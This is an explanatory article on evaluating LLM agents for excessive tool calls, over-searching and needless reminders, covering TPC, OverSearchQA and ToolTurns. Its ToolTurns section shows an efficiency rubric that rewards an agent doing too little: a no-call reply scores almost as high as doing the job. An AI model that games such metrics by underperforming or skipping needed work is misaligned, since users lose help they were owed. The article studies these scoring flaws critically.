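# How evaluators penalise LLM agents for repeated tool calls and unnecessary reminders

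## Why acting too often counts as a failure

An LLM agent is a large language model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling outside functions and reading the results. Evaluations of these agents have focused on whether they finish the task, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Redundant or Necessary?*. But an agent can finish the task and still act too often, by looking up information it could give without a tool, repeating a lookup when it already has the answer, or giving a person more reminders and questions than the help is worth. Benchmark designers, model trainers and companies that sell access to models have all written rules against this, but they all face the same difficulty because the easiest way for an agent to obey a rule against acting is to stop acting.

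Suppose someone asks a personal assistant when their dentist appointment is, and asks it to make sure they don't forget. The assistant reads the calendar and finds the appointment, Thursday at three, then reads the calendar three more times. It sets reminders for Wednesday evening, Thursday morning and Thursday at two, then replies with the correct time.

The assistant here is the agent, and each request it makes to the calendar or the reminder service is a tool call. This run contains seven tool calls. The four calendar lookups are read calls, which only fetch information, and the three reminders are write calls, which change something outside the model. The trajectory is the full record of the run in order: the person's message, the seven calls, their results and the reply. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of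 the world when the run ends. For example, if an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

A short program can count an agent's tool calls, but deciding whether the fourth calendar read was pointless takes some understanding. Evaluators often use an LLM judge for this, a second language model that scores the trajectory against a rubric of written criteria and score levels. For this run, the rubric might award 5 if every call brought new information or progress, 3 if one or two did not, and 1 if most were repeats. Even a rubric this simple doesn't specify whether the Thursday morning reminder counts as a repeat of the Wednesday evening one, so the judge has to guess.

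### Who pays for the extra calls

Extra tool calls cost money. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation gives a price of $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each, and a calendar lookup may carry no fee at all. The larger charge is usually for the text the model processes, because the whole history of the run usually goes back into the model at every round. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this set-up for coding agents. In the dentist run, with one call per round, the model processes the first calendar result seven more times before it has finished replying, the second six times, the third five and the fourth four, or 22 times in all. With one read and one reminder, it would have processed a single calendar result twice. The extra calls therefore multiply the billed calendar text by eleven, before any discount for cached text. Whoever runs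 the assistant or subscribes to it pays the bill, and the person who asked waits longer.

Extra results can also make the answer worse. Four identical calendar pages are probably harmless, but if the third read covered the whole year, it might also return a dentist appointment from March. The context, the text the model works from when it writes, would then contain two appointments that could be the answer. The user might get the wrong time and would have no way of knowing that a needless lookup caused it. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, describe how irrelevant material leads an agent to call its search tools again, which brings in more irrelevant material. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy context rot, and also discusses how models tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long input.

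Write calls cause a different kind of damage, and an overeager agent is only one of the causes. When a write times out, the action may already have taken effect, as Li (2026) explains in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. An agent that retries without checking can do it twice, while one that gives up may leave it undone. A duplicate Wednesday reminder is a nuisance, but a duplicate booking would take a clinic slot from another patient, so the harm can reach people who never used the assistant. Undoing the duplicate doesn't fully repair the damage. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even after a refund, because the customer was still charged.

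*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking whether the first request worked before retrying it. This adds a read call to avoid a duplicate write, so a rule that discourages reads will discourage this check too. Even with the check, a duplicate can occur if the first request is still travelling through the network, because the assistant finds no reminder and sets a new one before the original arrives. Services can prevent this with an idempotency key, a label attached to the request. The service carries out at most one request per label, so a retry under the same label adds nothing. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a shared standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only, or as safe to call again with the same arguments. Software is not supposed to assume either property if the tool isn't marked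 with it.

Finally, unnecessary reminders take up the user's attention. Three reminders cost the provider almost nothing, and no invoice or error log will show that the second and third were unwelcome. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that book rides, similarly distinguishes background work from demands on the user. An extra message often makes the user repeat something or wait, while an extra tool call may confirm that a car is available or help the agent follow a preference the user stated earlier.

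This is why a repeated lookup and a repeated reminder need different rules. Whether the lookup was needed depends on whether the earlier read failed and whether the calendar could have changed since, and an evaluator can usually get a fair idea of both from the trajectory. The three reminders are harder to judge. They are set for three different times, so a test for identical calls would not flag them. Someone who missed the last two appointments may want all three, while someone already in the waiting room wants none. Unless the person has said what they want, the evaluator can't tell from the trajectory.

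### Why a success score misses the problem

A score based only on success gives the assistant 1 if the person ends up with the right time and a working reminder, and 0 otherwise. A run with one read and one reminder scores 1, as does the run with four reads and three reminders. A run with fifteen reads and five reminders would also score 1, though it makes ten times as many calls as the first and sends the same reply. A developer comparing these assistants on this score would see no difference between them, and training on it would not favour two calls over twenty. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) gives a real example in which two models reach the same correct answer, but one makes an extra call when it already has the key fact.

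Replacing the success score with a raw count of calls would be worse, because an agent could get the best score on the dentist task by making no calls and inventing a time. Han and colleagues also point out that a ride-booking agent that checks the travel time to several pickup points will make more calls than one that guesses, but is more likely to respect what the user asked for. They therefore score efficiency only among successful runs. *Beyond the Final Answer* calls the weakness of this approach survivorship bias. The score omits failed runs, including those that waste the most calls, such as when an agent loops forty times and then gives up.

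### Four kinds of rule

The crudest rule is a hard cap: after a fixed number of calls, the next one fails or the run ends. An interruption budget is a cap on the number of optional questions an agent may put to the user in one task. A cap of one calendar read and one reminder would have reduced the dentist run to the two-call version. But if the first read had timed out, the cap would have blocked a justified retry, which is a repeated call made for a good reason, and the assistant would have had no calendar information. Anthropic's search limit works this way. Developers can cap the number of searches its models make in a turn, and failed searches count against the limit even though the company does not bill for them. A cap can also be too loose, depending on what it counts. xAI lets developers limit an agent's turns, and warns that a single turn may include several parallel calls. Under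 a cap of three turns, the dentist assistant could make all four reads in the first turn, set all three reminders in the second, and reply in the third.

A penalty on the count is gentler: every call is allowed, but each extra one lowers the score. Han and colleagues use this form:

$$U = \text{success} \times \lambda_{\text{tool}}^{\,e_{\text{tool}}} \times \lambda_{\text{turn}}^{\,e_{\text{turn}}}$$

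Success is 1 or 0. The two exponents are the numbers of tool calls and user messages above a reference level, which comes from people doing the same task by hand. Each λ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the reference for the dentist task is two calls, the discount factor for tool calls is 0.9 (an invented figure), and there are no extra messages. The seven-call run makes five extra calls and scores 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

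This penalty can rank the more annoying of two partly improved assistants higher. One reads the calendar once and sets three reminders, which is two calls too many, and scores 0.81. The other reads the calendar four times and sets one reminder, which is three calls too many, and scores 0.73. Counting messages to the user separately would not help, because Han and colleagues exclude tool calls from that count, and a reminder set through a tool is a tool call even though a person will have to read it.

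The penalty also goes wrong when the agent has to keep checking a changing source, which programmers call polling. Say the person adds, "and tell me if an earlier slot opens up". The assistant must now read the same clinic page repeatedly with the same arguments, and every read before the last will find no earlier slot. If the slot appears at the thirtieth check, a discount of 0.9 per extra call leaves almost none of the score, unless the reference level was set to allow for the waiting. *CARE-PO* (2026) states that a count cannot distinguish repeated calls from productive ones. Polling does involve a real trade-off, though. In *SentinelBench*, Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026) note that for monitoring agents in general, checking too often raises costs, while checking too rarely delays the response.

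A third approach judges whether each call was needed. A call is redundant if, given what the agent already had, it could not be expected to add information or progress. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of agents in conversation, uses a judge to sort every call this way, with separate categories for attempts and retries that had a good reason. The dentist assistant's first read would pass and the other three would fail, since nothing suggests the calendar changed in those few seconds. The thirty checks for an earlier slot could all pass.

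Judging a call by its result can penalise a sensible check that finds nothing new. Suppose the person's partner shares the calendar and often moves things. The assistant reads it again just before setting the reminder, and the time is the same. Hu and colleagues define a redundant step as one whose removal would leave the task still successful, so the extra check counts as redundant. Their scheme also labels a call redundant when it fails through a network error, which the agent could hardly have foreseen. The judge in *ToolTurns* is instead instructed to decide from the call and its arguments, not the response. The check then isn't counted as redundant, provided the judge can see somewhere in the trajectory that the partner moves things.

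The fourth kind of rule uses the person's stated preference. If they asked for one reminder, the evening before, two of the three reminders are too many. The same idea works for checks. Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* describes a monitoring system that proposes how often to check, shows the interval to the user as part of its plan, and lets the user change it. This suits the burden that no log records, because the person who bears it sets the number. But people base their preferences on what they expect to happen. If the clinic rings on Thursday morning to bring the appointment forward to noon, the one permitted reminder has already gone out with the old time, and an assistant that follows the preference exactly won't send another.

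### False alarms and misses

All of these rules address two errors. A false alarm is acting when nothing called for it, such as checking an unchanged calendar for the fourth time or reminding someone about a dentist appointment when they are already there. Over-searching, which means calling a search tool when the search does not improve the answer, is also a false alarm. A miss is failing to act when something did call for it, such as not rereading the calendar after the clinic has moved the appointment.

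Any limit on false alarms can raise the number of misses. Let p be the chance that the person needs a given reminder, M the loss from a miss and F the loss from a false alarm. The average loss is pM if the assistant stays silent and (1 − p)F if it sends the reminder, so sending is better whenever p is greater than F/(F + M). If a missed appointment is nine times as bad as a needless reminder, the assistant should send anything with more than a 10 per cent chance of being needed. If an added penalty triples F, the threshold rises to 25 per cent and the assistant stops sending the reminders that fall between the two figures, even though between 10 and 25 per cent of them would have been needed.

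Better information can reduce both false alarms and misses. For example, an assistant that learns the person is already in the waiting room can skip the reminder without risking a miss. A limit on how often the assistant acts adds no information, so on its own it mostly trades fewer false alarms for more misses.

An evaluation that tests for only one of the errors does not show whether an agent has reduced it by making more of the other. "One-sided evals create one-sided optimization", as Anthropic puts it. For example, a test that only checks whether an agent searches when it should may produce an agent that searches for almost everything. A test that only penalises needless calls would give full marks to an assistant that never opens the calendar. Maldaner and colleagues test for both errors in their monitoring benchmark. An agent fails if it reports the event too early or has reported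 nothing by the end. In 20 of the 100 tasks the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out. A fair test of the dentist assistant would need a similar mix, with some weeks in which the clinic moves the appointment and the patient arrives on time only if the assistant checks the calendar again, and plenty of weeks in which nothing changes.

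## Searching when no search is needed

An unnecessary search adds cost and can also make an agent's answer worse, because models often fail to ignore unhelpful results. When the model Kimi-K2 was asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis without a search tool, it replied that nobody has ever confirmed a location. With the tool, it ran one search and gave the latitude and longitude of a rock formation in Mauritania. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reports this example and measures how often searching makes answers worse in this way.

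### Questions with no answer to find

The OverSearchQA benchmark has 1,188 questions, and half of them (594) can't be answered as asked. Of these, 146 ask about something nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Another 192 rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay. The other 256 leave out something essential, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the US state. The correct response to all 594 is to abstain, which can mean admitting ignorance, pointing out the mistake or asking what the person meant.

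Unanswerable questions expose over-searching because no search can answer them. An agent that searches for a fact it already knows usually still answers correctly, so its accuracy score doesn't reflect the unnecessary search. But if it searches for information about a tiger's eggs, it will find pages about tigers and pages about eggs, and may combine them into an answer.

A model might spot the unanswerable questions by their style, so the team paired each one with an answerable question of similar meaning and length. They also removed questions that might have become answerable since they were written, such as one about the death of a television character who was still alive at the time.

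Nine models answered every question both with and without search. They included models with 3 billion parameters and much larger ones such as Qwen3-235B. Two of the nine were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before replying. A tenth model, OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, always had search on. In the standard set-up, a model could search a 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times, and each search returned three passages.

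GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. Under its instructions, an agent that expresses doubt but keeps searching has not abstained. However, the judging template contains only the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, so the judge may be unable to tell whether the agent kept searching. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 84 of 100 replies. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, it labelled the reply an abstention and the human did not, so the abstention scores may be slightly too high.

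With search, the models answered 68.8 per cent of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5 per cent. Correct abstention fell from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent. Xie and colleagues report these changes in relative terms, as a 24.0 per cent gain and a 12.8 per cent loss.

Most of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8 to 27.5 per cent. Without that model, the average abstention rate drops only from 52.7 to 50.2 per cent, while the gain on answerable questions remains at nearly 13 points. This smaller drop is about four points on questions with false premises or missing context, and zero on questions about unknown facts. Search therefore did limited harm to most of these models. The larger problem is that, even without search, they failed to abstain on nearly half of the unanswerable questions.

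Newer models show a larger effect on harder questions. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 889 unanswerable questions that take several steps to work through, and counts a refusal as correct only if the model gives the right reason. Adding search lowered the rate of correct refusals for nine of ten models. GPT-5.4 fell from 28.5 to 25.2 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 31.6 to 17.0. Depending on the model, search corrected 4 to 17 per cent of the cases the model had got wrong without it, but overturned 20 to 67 per cent of the correct refusals. The team switched off the models' explicit thinking modes, which may have made the results worse. Some runs also failed because the agent used up its eight searches without replying.

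### Tokens Per Correctness

To put accuracy and cost into one number, Xie and colleagues introduce Tokens Per Correctness, or TPC:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + \lambda x_q + \mu |S_q|\right)}{\sum_q \text{Correct}(q)}$$

For each question q, g is the number of tokens the model writes (a token is a word or part of a word), x is the number it reads, including the search results, and |S| is the number of searches. The weights λ = 0.25 and μ = 500 count each token read as a quarter of a written token and each search as 500 written tokens. Correct(q) is 1 if the model answers an answerable question correctly or abstains on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. A lower TPC is better.

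Suppose two agents each get 100 questions, half of them unanswerable. For each question, the first agent searches once, reads 800 tokens and writes 100, which comes to 100 + 0.25 × 800 + 500 = 800. It answers 36 questions correctly and abstains correctly on 24, so its TPC is 80,000/60, or about 1,333. The second agent never searches and replies "I don't know" to everything. For each question, it reads 200 tokens and writes 10, which comes to 60. It is correct on all 50 unanswerable questions, so its TPC is 6,000/50 = 120.

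The second agent is useless, yet TPC makes it look eleven times as efficient as the first. It would still look better with a more realistic mix of questions. If only 10 of the 100 questions were unanswerable, the second agent would score 600 and the first, with the same success rates, about 1,150. Xie and colleagues report the two accuracies alongside TPC, and these would show the problem, since the second agent would get 0 per cent on answerable questions. But a developer who optimised TPC alone would reward an agent for doing nothing.

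TPC also depends heavily on the price of a search. The team say they based μ on a search price of $5 per 1,000 and an output price of $0.60 per million tokens. At those prices, one search costs as much as 8,333 written tokens, rather than the 500 their formula assumes. An agent that writes 2,000 extra tokens of reasoning to avoid one search therefore looks wasteful under the formula, even though it would save money.

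Longer reasoning also raises TPC, so the team measured unnecessary searching more directly. They took six models' correct replies, cut off the later searches and made the model answer from what remained. The models had averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is an excess of about 70 per cent, but only roughly one needless search for every four questions. The measure leaves out every question the model got wrong, including failed abstentions, which had the highest TPC of any outcome for most models.

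### What makes it worse

Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled its TPC, from 517 to 1,492, with almost no effect on accuracy. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1 to 74.6 per cent and its abstention rate fell from 46.6 to 45.4 per cent, changes of about three and seven questions out of 594. In a comparison with GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, the deep research system had the highest answer accuracy but the lowest abstention accuracy. Its TPC was about 38,900, more than 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search.

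A separate test used o4-mini's own search tool and varied how many search turns the model could take. Its accuracy over both kinds of question rose from 57.4 per cent with no search to 60.9 with up to three turns, then stayed level or fell slightly. Most of that gain came from the first search. Its score on abstention alone fell from 52.3 per cent with no search to 46.3 with up to nineteen turns.

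Poor search results lead to more searching. Replacing the 2025 Wikipedia with a noisy web collection that had no Wikipedia pages raised TPC from 733 to 2,607 across six models, while answer accuracy and abstention accuracy barely changed. An outdated Wikipedia from 2018 raised TPC to 900 and lowered abstention accuracy by about two points. Live web search gave the highest answer accuracy, 72.3 per cent, but the lowest abstention accuracy, 46.5 per cent.

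One likely reason is that people write down what they know far more often than what nobody knows. Only 13 to 22 per cent of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question was flawed or had no answer. Models abstained 89 to 99 per cent of the time when all the retrieved documents contained such a sign, and 16 to 20 per cent of the time when none did. This doesn't prove that the documents caused the abstentions, since an obviously silly question may be easy to reject and also more likely to have pages debunking it.

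Earlier questions in a conversation also affect how often a model abstains. GPT-4o-mini was tested on conversations of one to nine turns, all ending with the same test questions. It became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones, while its abstention rate held steady or improved slightly after a run of unanswerable ones. TPC rose with conversation length in both cases, partly because the model had more text to read.

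### Getting the agent to stop

Short of training models to search less, the simplest remedy is to tell them that they may abstain. Xie and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on six models. A plain warning that the question may be unanswerable raised correct abstention by 10.0 points on average, lowered answer accuracy by 1.5 points and reduced TPC by 24 per cent. Adding worked examples of when to abstain raised correct abstention by 13.2 points, lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and reduced TPC by 20 per cent. A separate step, in which the model first classified the question as answerable or not, raised correct abstention by 11.3 points, lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and reduced TPC by 9 per cent.

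These trades look good partly because half of the benchmark's questions are unanswerable. If u is the share of unanswerable questions, the worked examples change overall accuracy by 13.2u − 1.8(1 − u) points, which is a loss when u is below 12 per cent. For Llama-3.3-70B, the plain warning lowered answer accuracy by 5.5 points and raised accuracy on unanswerable questions by 17.2, so it improves overall accuracy only when more than about a quarter of the questions are unanswerable. These calculations treat a wrong answer and a needless "I don't know" as equally bad. Someone who considers a confident error worse would accept the warning at a lower share.

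The team also tried to change what the search returns by adding ten artificial documents per question explaining why the information might be unavailable. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the documents ranked too low for the models to see them. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tests a more direct version, in which the search tool returns a refusal when its index holds no answer. This works with closed models too, since only the tool has to change. For agents that respect the refusal, the limiting factor is how well the tool can detect that its index holds no answer.

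An agent may keep searching even when it judges its results useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that they could make return paragraphs about unrelated subjects. When the researchers asked, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether the latest result was useful, models rated these results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7 per cent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

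Telling the agents about their budget of eight actions mostly made the smaller models wait until the last one to answer. Doubling the budget roughly doubled these models' calls to a failing source without improving their performance. A written instruction to answer after five useless results had only a partial effect.

Enforcing that rule in the surrounding software worked better. After five consecutive results that the agent judged useless, the software allowed it only to answer, and success with a failing source rose for every model. A useful result resets the count, so unlike a fixed cap, the rule does not cut off a search that is going well. It could still cut off a source that was about to recover, but the main experiment hardly tests this, because none of its temporary failures at the start of a run lasted longer than three results.

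### Necessity, utility and affordability

OverSearchQA gives each question the same answerable or unanswerable label for every model, but whether a model needs to search also depends on what it knows. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier work for letting annotators or a judge decide whether a tool is needed without considering the model using it.

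Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, divide the decision into three parts. Necessity is whether the model fails to reach an acceptable answer without help. Utility is how much the tool improves or worsens the answer. Affordability is whether the improvement justifies the cost. If a model scores s₀ without the tool and s₁ when it has to use it, the utility of the call is

$$\Delta = s_1 - s_0$$

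A model that already scores 1 out of 1 can't improve by calling a tool, so the model's need limits the call's utility. But a model may need help that the tool doesn't provide. If the budget covers only K calls, it is best to use them on the K questions with the largest positive Δ.

The researchers measure true need by running each question without the tool and checking whether the score falls below a threshold. They measure true utility by running the question again with a forced call. To measure perceived need, they ask the model whether it knows the answer or needs help, without describing the tool. Perceived utility is whether the model calls the tool when it has the choice.

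In the main test, each model wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people, places and other things mentioned in real chatbot conversations. The score is the share of the paragraph's claims that another model found correct after checking them on the web. The results for the six open models are below. The figures in brackets are the share of questions for which each model searched.

| Model | No search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
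|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |

Three of the models searched almost every time, when searching a little over half the time would have been best. Mistral never searched and scored 13 points lower than it would have by always searching. GPT-OSS searched about half as often as it should have. A general instruction to search less might help the first three, but it would make GPT-OSS worse and do nothing for Mistral. The hindsight column probably overstates what is possible, because taking the better of two scores for each question also picks up any luck in the scoring.

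Forcing GPT-OSS to search improved 44 per cent of the answers that needed improvement, but worsened 32 per cent of the 150 that were already good. When asked about "Sky Blue", the model described the colour and got a perfect score. After a search, it wrote about Coventry City Football Club and a women's team in New Jersey, and scored 0.58.

In a repeat of the test with Perplexity's search engine, GPT-OSS chose to search 144 times, and 65 of those searches did not help. It also skipped 94 searches that would have helped.

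The results for calculators were similar. All six models did worse on word problems with large numbers when they had to use a calculator, and Mistral's score fell from 0.52 to 0.28. But on squaring very large numbers, Qwen3-30B-A3B's score rose from 0.01 to 1.00. Both tests used the same tool, but the word problems also required the model to work out what to calculate.

Models were poor at budgeting too. The researchers told them the price of a call, the total budget and how many calls they had made, and in one version also how many remained. Most models overspent even when told how many calls remained, and none controlled its use without that number. They also chose their calls badly compared with the ideal plan, though the comparison is a little unfair because the plan is made with all 500 questions known in advance, while the model gets them one at a time.

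A model's internal activity may be a better guide to whether it needs to search than its own report. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict this need from the model's internal activity just before it answers. With searches capped at 40 per cent of questions, letting the classifier choose which questions got a search raised the score for five of the six models and left the sixth unchanged. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, used a similar signal to cut tool calls by 38 per cent, with a 1.7 per cent loss of accuracy.

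Utility is harder to predict, because it depends on what the tool will return and whether the model can use it. On the word problems, the need classifier made Mistral use the calculator far more often than it would have on its own, and the score dropped from 0.51 to 0.43. The classifier predicted only whether Mistral needed help, and the calculator often didn't help.

### When reading has a consequence

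An ideal reasoner could avoid all of these failures by ignoring bad results. For the same reason, free information never hurts a single decision maker in classical decision theory. But getting information sometimes changes the situation. Opening a message can send a read receipt, and a laboratory test can use up the only sample. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tests whether agents notice when looking has side effects like these.

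The experiment uses 60 short stories, which Zhang calls worlds. In one, a dance troupe needs a golden dragon head on its van and has to go to the correct gate of a parade. The van has already left, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the head was on it. The agent can travel back in time once and load the head itself. Before it goes, it may read a notice that names the gate and look at a photo of the head's usual place, taken after the van left.

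Under one rule, reading only gives information. Under the other, the lock rule, anything the agent has read stays true after the agent travels back, so if the photo shows the head still on its stand, the agent can no longer load it. The best plan, which always works, is to read the notice and load the head without looking at the photo. Looking at the photo first cuts the chance of success to 30 per cent.

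Thirty of the worlds contain a trap like the photo. In another fifteen, the agent must read a particular record to do well. In the last fifteen, the important record locks something but is still worth reading. An agent can't do well across all three groups just by reading less. Five models played 20,520 episodes, and a program calculated the best possible move at each step.

The table shows how often each model read the trap under the lock rule and under three versions of the rule with added warnings. Nearly all of these reads lowered the chance of success.

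| Model | Lock rule only | One general warning | General warning on every record | Note saying what each record locks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 14% | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 27% | 6% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 27% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 71% | 70% | 81% |

With the lock rule alone, Sonnet succeeded in 67 per cent of the trap worlds, compared with 91 per cent for the best policy. Haiku and Luna seem to have understood the rule, because they almost never attempted the change they needed once a record had locked it, but they hadn't applied the rule before reading.

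The general warning is that reading a record can make some changes impossible. Putting it on every record worked much better than stating it once, and about as well as naming what each record locks. The warning doesn't identify the trap, since it also appears on harmless records. But in the trap worlds that also contained a record the agent needed, Haiku, Luna and Sonnet still read that record in at least 95 per cent of episodes. Zhang suggests that a warning in each tool's description might similarly work better than one in the agent's general instructions, but did not test this.

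The stories are artificial, and they make the downside of looking explicit, which is rare in real tools. The exact rates also depend on the wording. When Zhang paraphrased the lock rule, Sonnet's trap reads rose from 56 to 77 per cent.

The more specific notes reduced misses as well as false alarms. In the worlds with an essential record, Sonnet read it in 89 per cent of episodes under the lock rule alone and in all of them with the notes. In the worlds where the important record locks something but is worth reading anyway, Haiku, Luna and Sonnet still read it at least 97 per cent of the time with the notes. Zhang never tried putting the general warning on every record in those worlds, so it might have led the models to skip a record they should have read.

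## ToolTurns: an efficiency score that rewarded doing too little

The question about a tiger's eggs has a known correct response, so a researcher can work out which searches an agent didn't need. This is harder for most tasks that use tools, because the request is vague, the agent has dozens of functions to choose from, some of them return errors, and several different sequences of calls would work. *ToolTurns*, published in November 2026, uses an LLM judge to decide which calls were unnecessary. It is a useful test of this approach because it prints the judge's full instructions and scores task success separately. The agent with the best efficiency score had the second-worst success rate.

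### Three requests and two kinds of score

The benchmark has 2,620 problems, and each produces one dialogue between the agent and a language model playing the user. The first request always leaves out something the agent needs. In one problem, the user asks when the "big game" is, and the agent must ask a clarifying question to learn that they mean the Los Angeles Lakers in October. After the agent answers, the language model invents a follow-up request based on that answer, and later a second one, so every dialogue contains three requests.

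The agent can call an average of 26.5 functions per problem. These return saved responses rather than live results, and when no response is saved, a model makes up a plausible one. Some results are wrong or useless, so the agent has to decide how long to keep trying a broken tool.

Nine models took part as agents. The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which was also one of the nine. It scored each dialogue on five aspects, using separate instructions for each and choosing from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Consistency is whether the agent stuck to the facts it had taken from tools, and relevance is whether its calls suited the request. Correctness is whether it reported the tool results accurately. Adaptability covers how it dealt with errors and vague requests. Together with efficiency, they make up the overall score:

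$$S = 0.30\,\text{correctness} + 0.20\,(\text{consistency} + \text{relevance} + \text{efficiency}) + 0.10\,\text{adaptability}$$

This formula doesn't include task success. To measure success, the judge decides separately for each of the three requests whether the agent fully met it. A partly useful answer counts as a failure.

### The efficiency instructions

The judge first roughly estimates the smallest number of tool calls the task needs. It bases this estimate on the dialogue, the list of available functions and the final answer, without a reference solution.

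Next, it sorts every call into one of four categories. An efficient call adds new information and belongs to a minimal solution. A redundant call repeats earlier work, adds nothing or was avoidable with better planning. A justified attempt was sensible but returned an error or nothing useful. A justified retry repeats a call because the earlier result failed, was incomplete or was ambiguous, or because the function returns data likely to change during a short conversation. The judge has to disregard what the call returned, so an agent shouldn't lose marks for bad luck.

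The form the judge fills in has fields for efficient calls, redundant calls and justified retries, but mistakenly omits one for justified attempts. A judge that follows the instructions has nowhere to record a sensible call that failed, and might put it in another field.

Finally, the judge picks a score. A dialogue with no redundancy gets 1, and one or two slightly wasteful steps lower the score to 0.75. Several redundant calls on the way to a useful solution mean 0.5, many mean 0.25, and chaotic use of tools means 0. These levels depend on how many calls are wasted rather than what share of the total they make up, so two redundant calls out of twenty may lower the score as much as two out of four. If two levels seem to fit, the judge has to choose the lower one.

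None of this applies to an agent that never calls a tool. Full marks are reasonable if the task needed no tools, but the instruction is to "Score 1.0 even if tools should have been used." The rule about choosing the lower score when unsure can't affect this agent either, because the instruction leaves no doubt about which score to give.

The relevance instructions are supposed to deal with this case by giving 0 if the request required a tool and the agent made no calls in the entire dialogue. But relevance and efficiency have the same weight, so the 0.20 the agent is guaranteed on efficiency offsets the 0.20 it loses on relevance.

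In the earlier dentist example, the assistant read the calendar four times and set three reminders. At least three of those calls were redundant, or five if the judge counts the extra reminders. That could be "several" or "many", so the judge should choose 0.25. Relevance should be 1, because every call concerned the appointment and the judge is instructed to ignore redundancy when scoring relevance. The assistant also gave the correct time, never contradicted itself and met no errors, so it gets full marks on the other three aspects. Its overall score is 0.85.

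An assistant that makes no calls and replies, "Please check your calendar," gets 0 for relevance and 1 for efficiency. It also gets 1 for consistency, since it reused no facts from tools, and 1 for correctness, since its reply doesn't rely on any. Adaptability is 1 by default when nothing went wrong. Its overall score is 0.80, 0.05 below the assistant that did the job. If the first assistant had also made one minor error in copying the clinic's address, its score would have dropped to 0.775 and it would have come second.

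A real judge might not apply the instructions so literally. But seven of the nine models in the benchmark have average overall scores below 0.80.

### What the nine agents did

The table lists the agents from fewest to most tool calls. Questions to the user don't count as tool calls here. The last column shows the share of all requests that the agent fully met.

| Agent | Tool calls per dialogue | Efficiency | Overall score | Requests met |
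|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.6 | 0.696 | 0.817 | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.2 | 0.604 | 0.809 | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.3 | 0.573 | 0.740 | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 10.3 | 0.520 | 0.709 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.6 | 0.529 | 0.759 | 67.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.7 | 0.494 | 0.693 | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 14.0 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.6 | 0.433 | 0.646 | 57.0% |
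| GLM-5.2 | 17.4 | 0.439 | 0.685 | 67.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini made barely more than one call per request. It ranked first on efficiency and on the overall score, but eighth on success. Only GPT-OSS-120B had a lower success score, partly because in 56.1 per cent of its dialogues it wrote at least one answer as ordinary text instead of using the function that closes a request. GLM-5.2 made almost five times as many calls as GPT-5.4-mini and met more requests than any agent except Claude Opus 4.8.

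Across the nine agents, the ranking by overall score and the ranking by success have a correlation of 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The efficiency ranking is almost the same as the ranking by fewest calls, with a correlation of about 0.97, calculated from the figures in the table. The exemptions for sensible attempts and retries therefore made hardly any difference to the order. The judge wasn't necessarily just counting calls, because agents that make more calls may also waste more of them. The number of calls and the success rate have a correlation of about 0.03, so how often an agent used its tools was almost unrelated to how often it met the request.

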